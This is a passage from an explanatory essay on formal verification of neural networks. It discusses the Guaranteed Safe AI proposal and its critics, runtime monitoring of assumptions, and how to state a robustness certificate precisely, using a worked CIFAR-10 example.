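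| Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025 | About a trillion | No robustness proof |

Kimi K2 is nearly 600,000 times as large as the biggest network tested with activation pattern trees. But the billion-parameter result that Murray cites shows that size alone doesn't prevent a robustness proof. Lipschitz methods avoid searching through cases, and researchers design the networks to keep the Lipschitz constant small. Language models aren't designed this way, and their developers would still need to decide what to prove.

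### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs that cover far more than images. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof certificate that others can audit, or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

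A local robustness certificate is a very small example of this scheme, with a set of pictures as its world model. But the scheme doesn't necessarily require a proof about a trillion parameters. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann describes systems in which the verifier checks what a powerful AI proposes to do before it acts. One version pairs an advanced controller with a more conservative backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, so nobody has to analyse the advanced controller.

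The dispute is mainly about the world model. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that a proof can cover only a rough approximation of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification on its onboard software. The proof covered the software's design but not the landing, and a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

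Ammann replies that a world model must be sound but needn't be exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. She also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a safer mode if observations don't fit the model. Agustin Martínez Suñé, answering Dickson, adds that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities.

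Ammann is right that a model need not be exact, but a sound model can still be too imprecise to be useful. Bound propagation can also produce ranges that are too wide, but a neural network verifier can narrow them because it has every weight of the network. Nobody has a comparable description of a human body or a crowd. The proposal therefore looks most realistic for simple engineered systems, such as railway signals, and weakest for harms that depend on biology or human behaviour.

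Every safety guarantee for an AI system depends on assumptions, and monitoring can reveal when they fail. For example, a collision-avoidance proof might assume that sensor readings stay within stated ranges, and a simple program can check that they do. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This goes too far, but the critic has a fair point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests that no assumptions remain.

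Ammann also expects advanced AI to help build world models. Murray's project shows that AI can already do much of the proof writing, but he still had to audit the definitions and theorem statements. These definitions and statements correspond to the world model and the specification, which critics doubt anyone can get right.

Ammann also lists the objection that outsiders may be unable to verify a proof independently. An aviation assessor can compare the network file on an aircraft with the one named in a certificate, but someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering.

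### How to word a claim

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that expectations about "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They did not measure what users believe, but the risk is plausible. A checked certificate could increase it, because readers may forget that the independent program confirmed only the mathematics. People outside the field may also take "certified" to mean that an authority has approved the product.

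A precise claim would reduce this risk. "This network is certified robust" omits everything a reader needs to know. If somebody had checked a certificate for every unsat answer on the CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy, an accurate claim would be:

For 6,604 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the checker accepted a proof that changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 does not alter the network's answer, assuming the network computes without rounding. The network misclassified 1,646 images. Of the rest, the verifier found a change that altered the answer for 1,092 and ran out of time on 658. The proofs do not cover other images, other kinds of change, or rounding in the deployed software.

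The claim should also name the checker and repeat the certificate's file fingerprints, so that readers can tell when the certificate no longer applies. For example, developers often convert a network's weights to a lower precision before release, which creates a different network that the old certificates don't cover.
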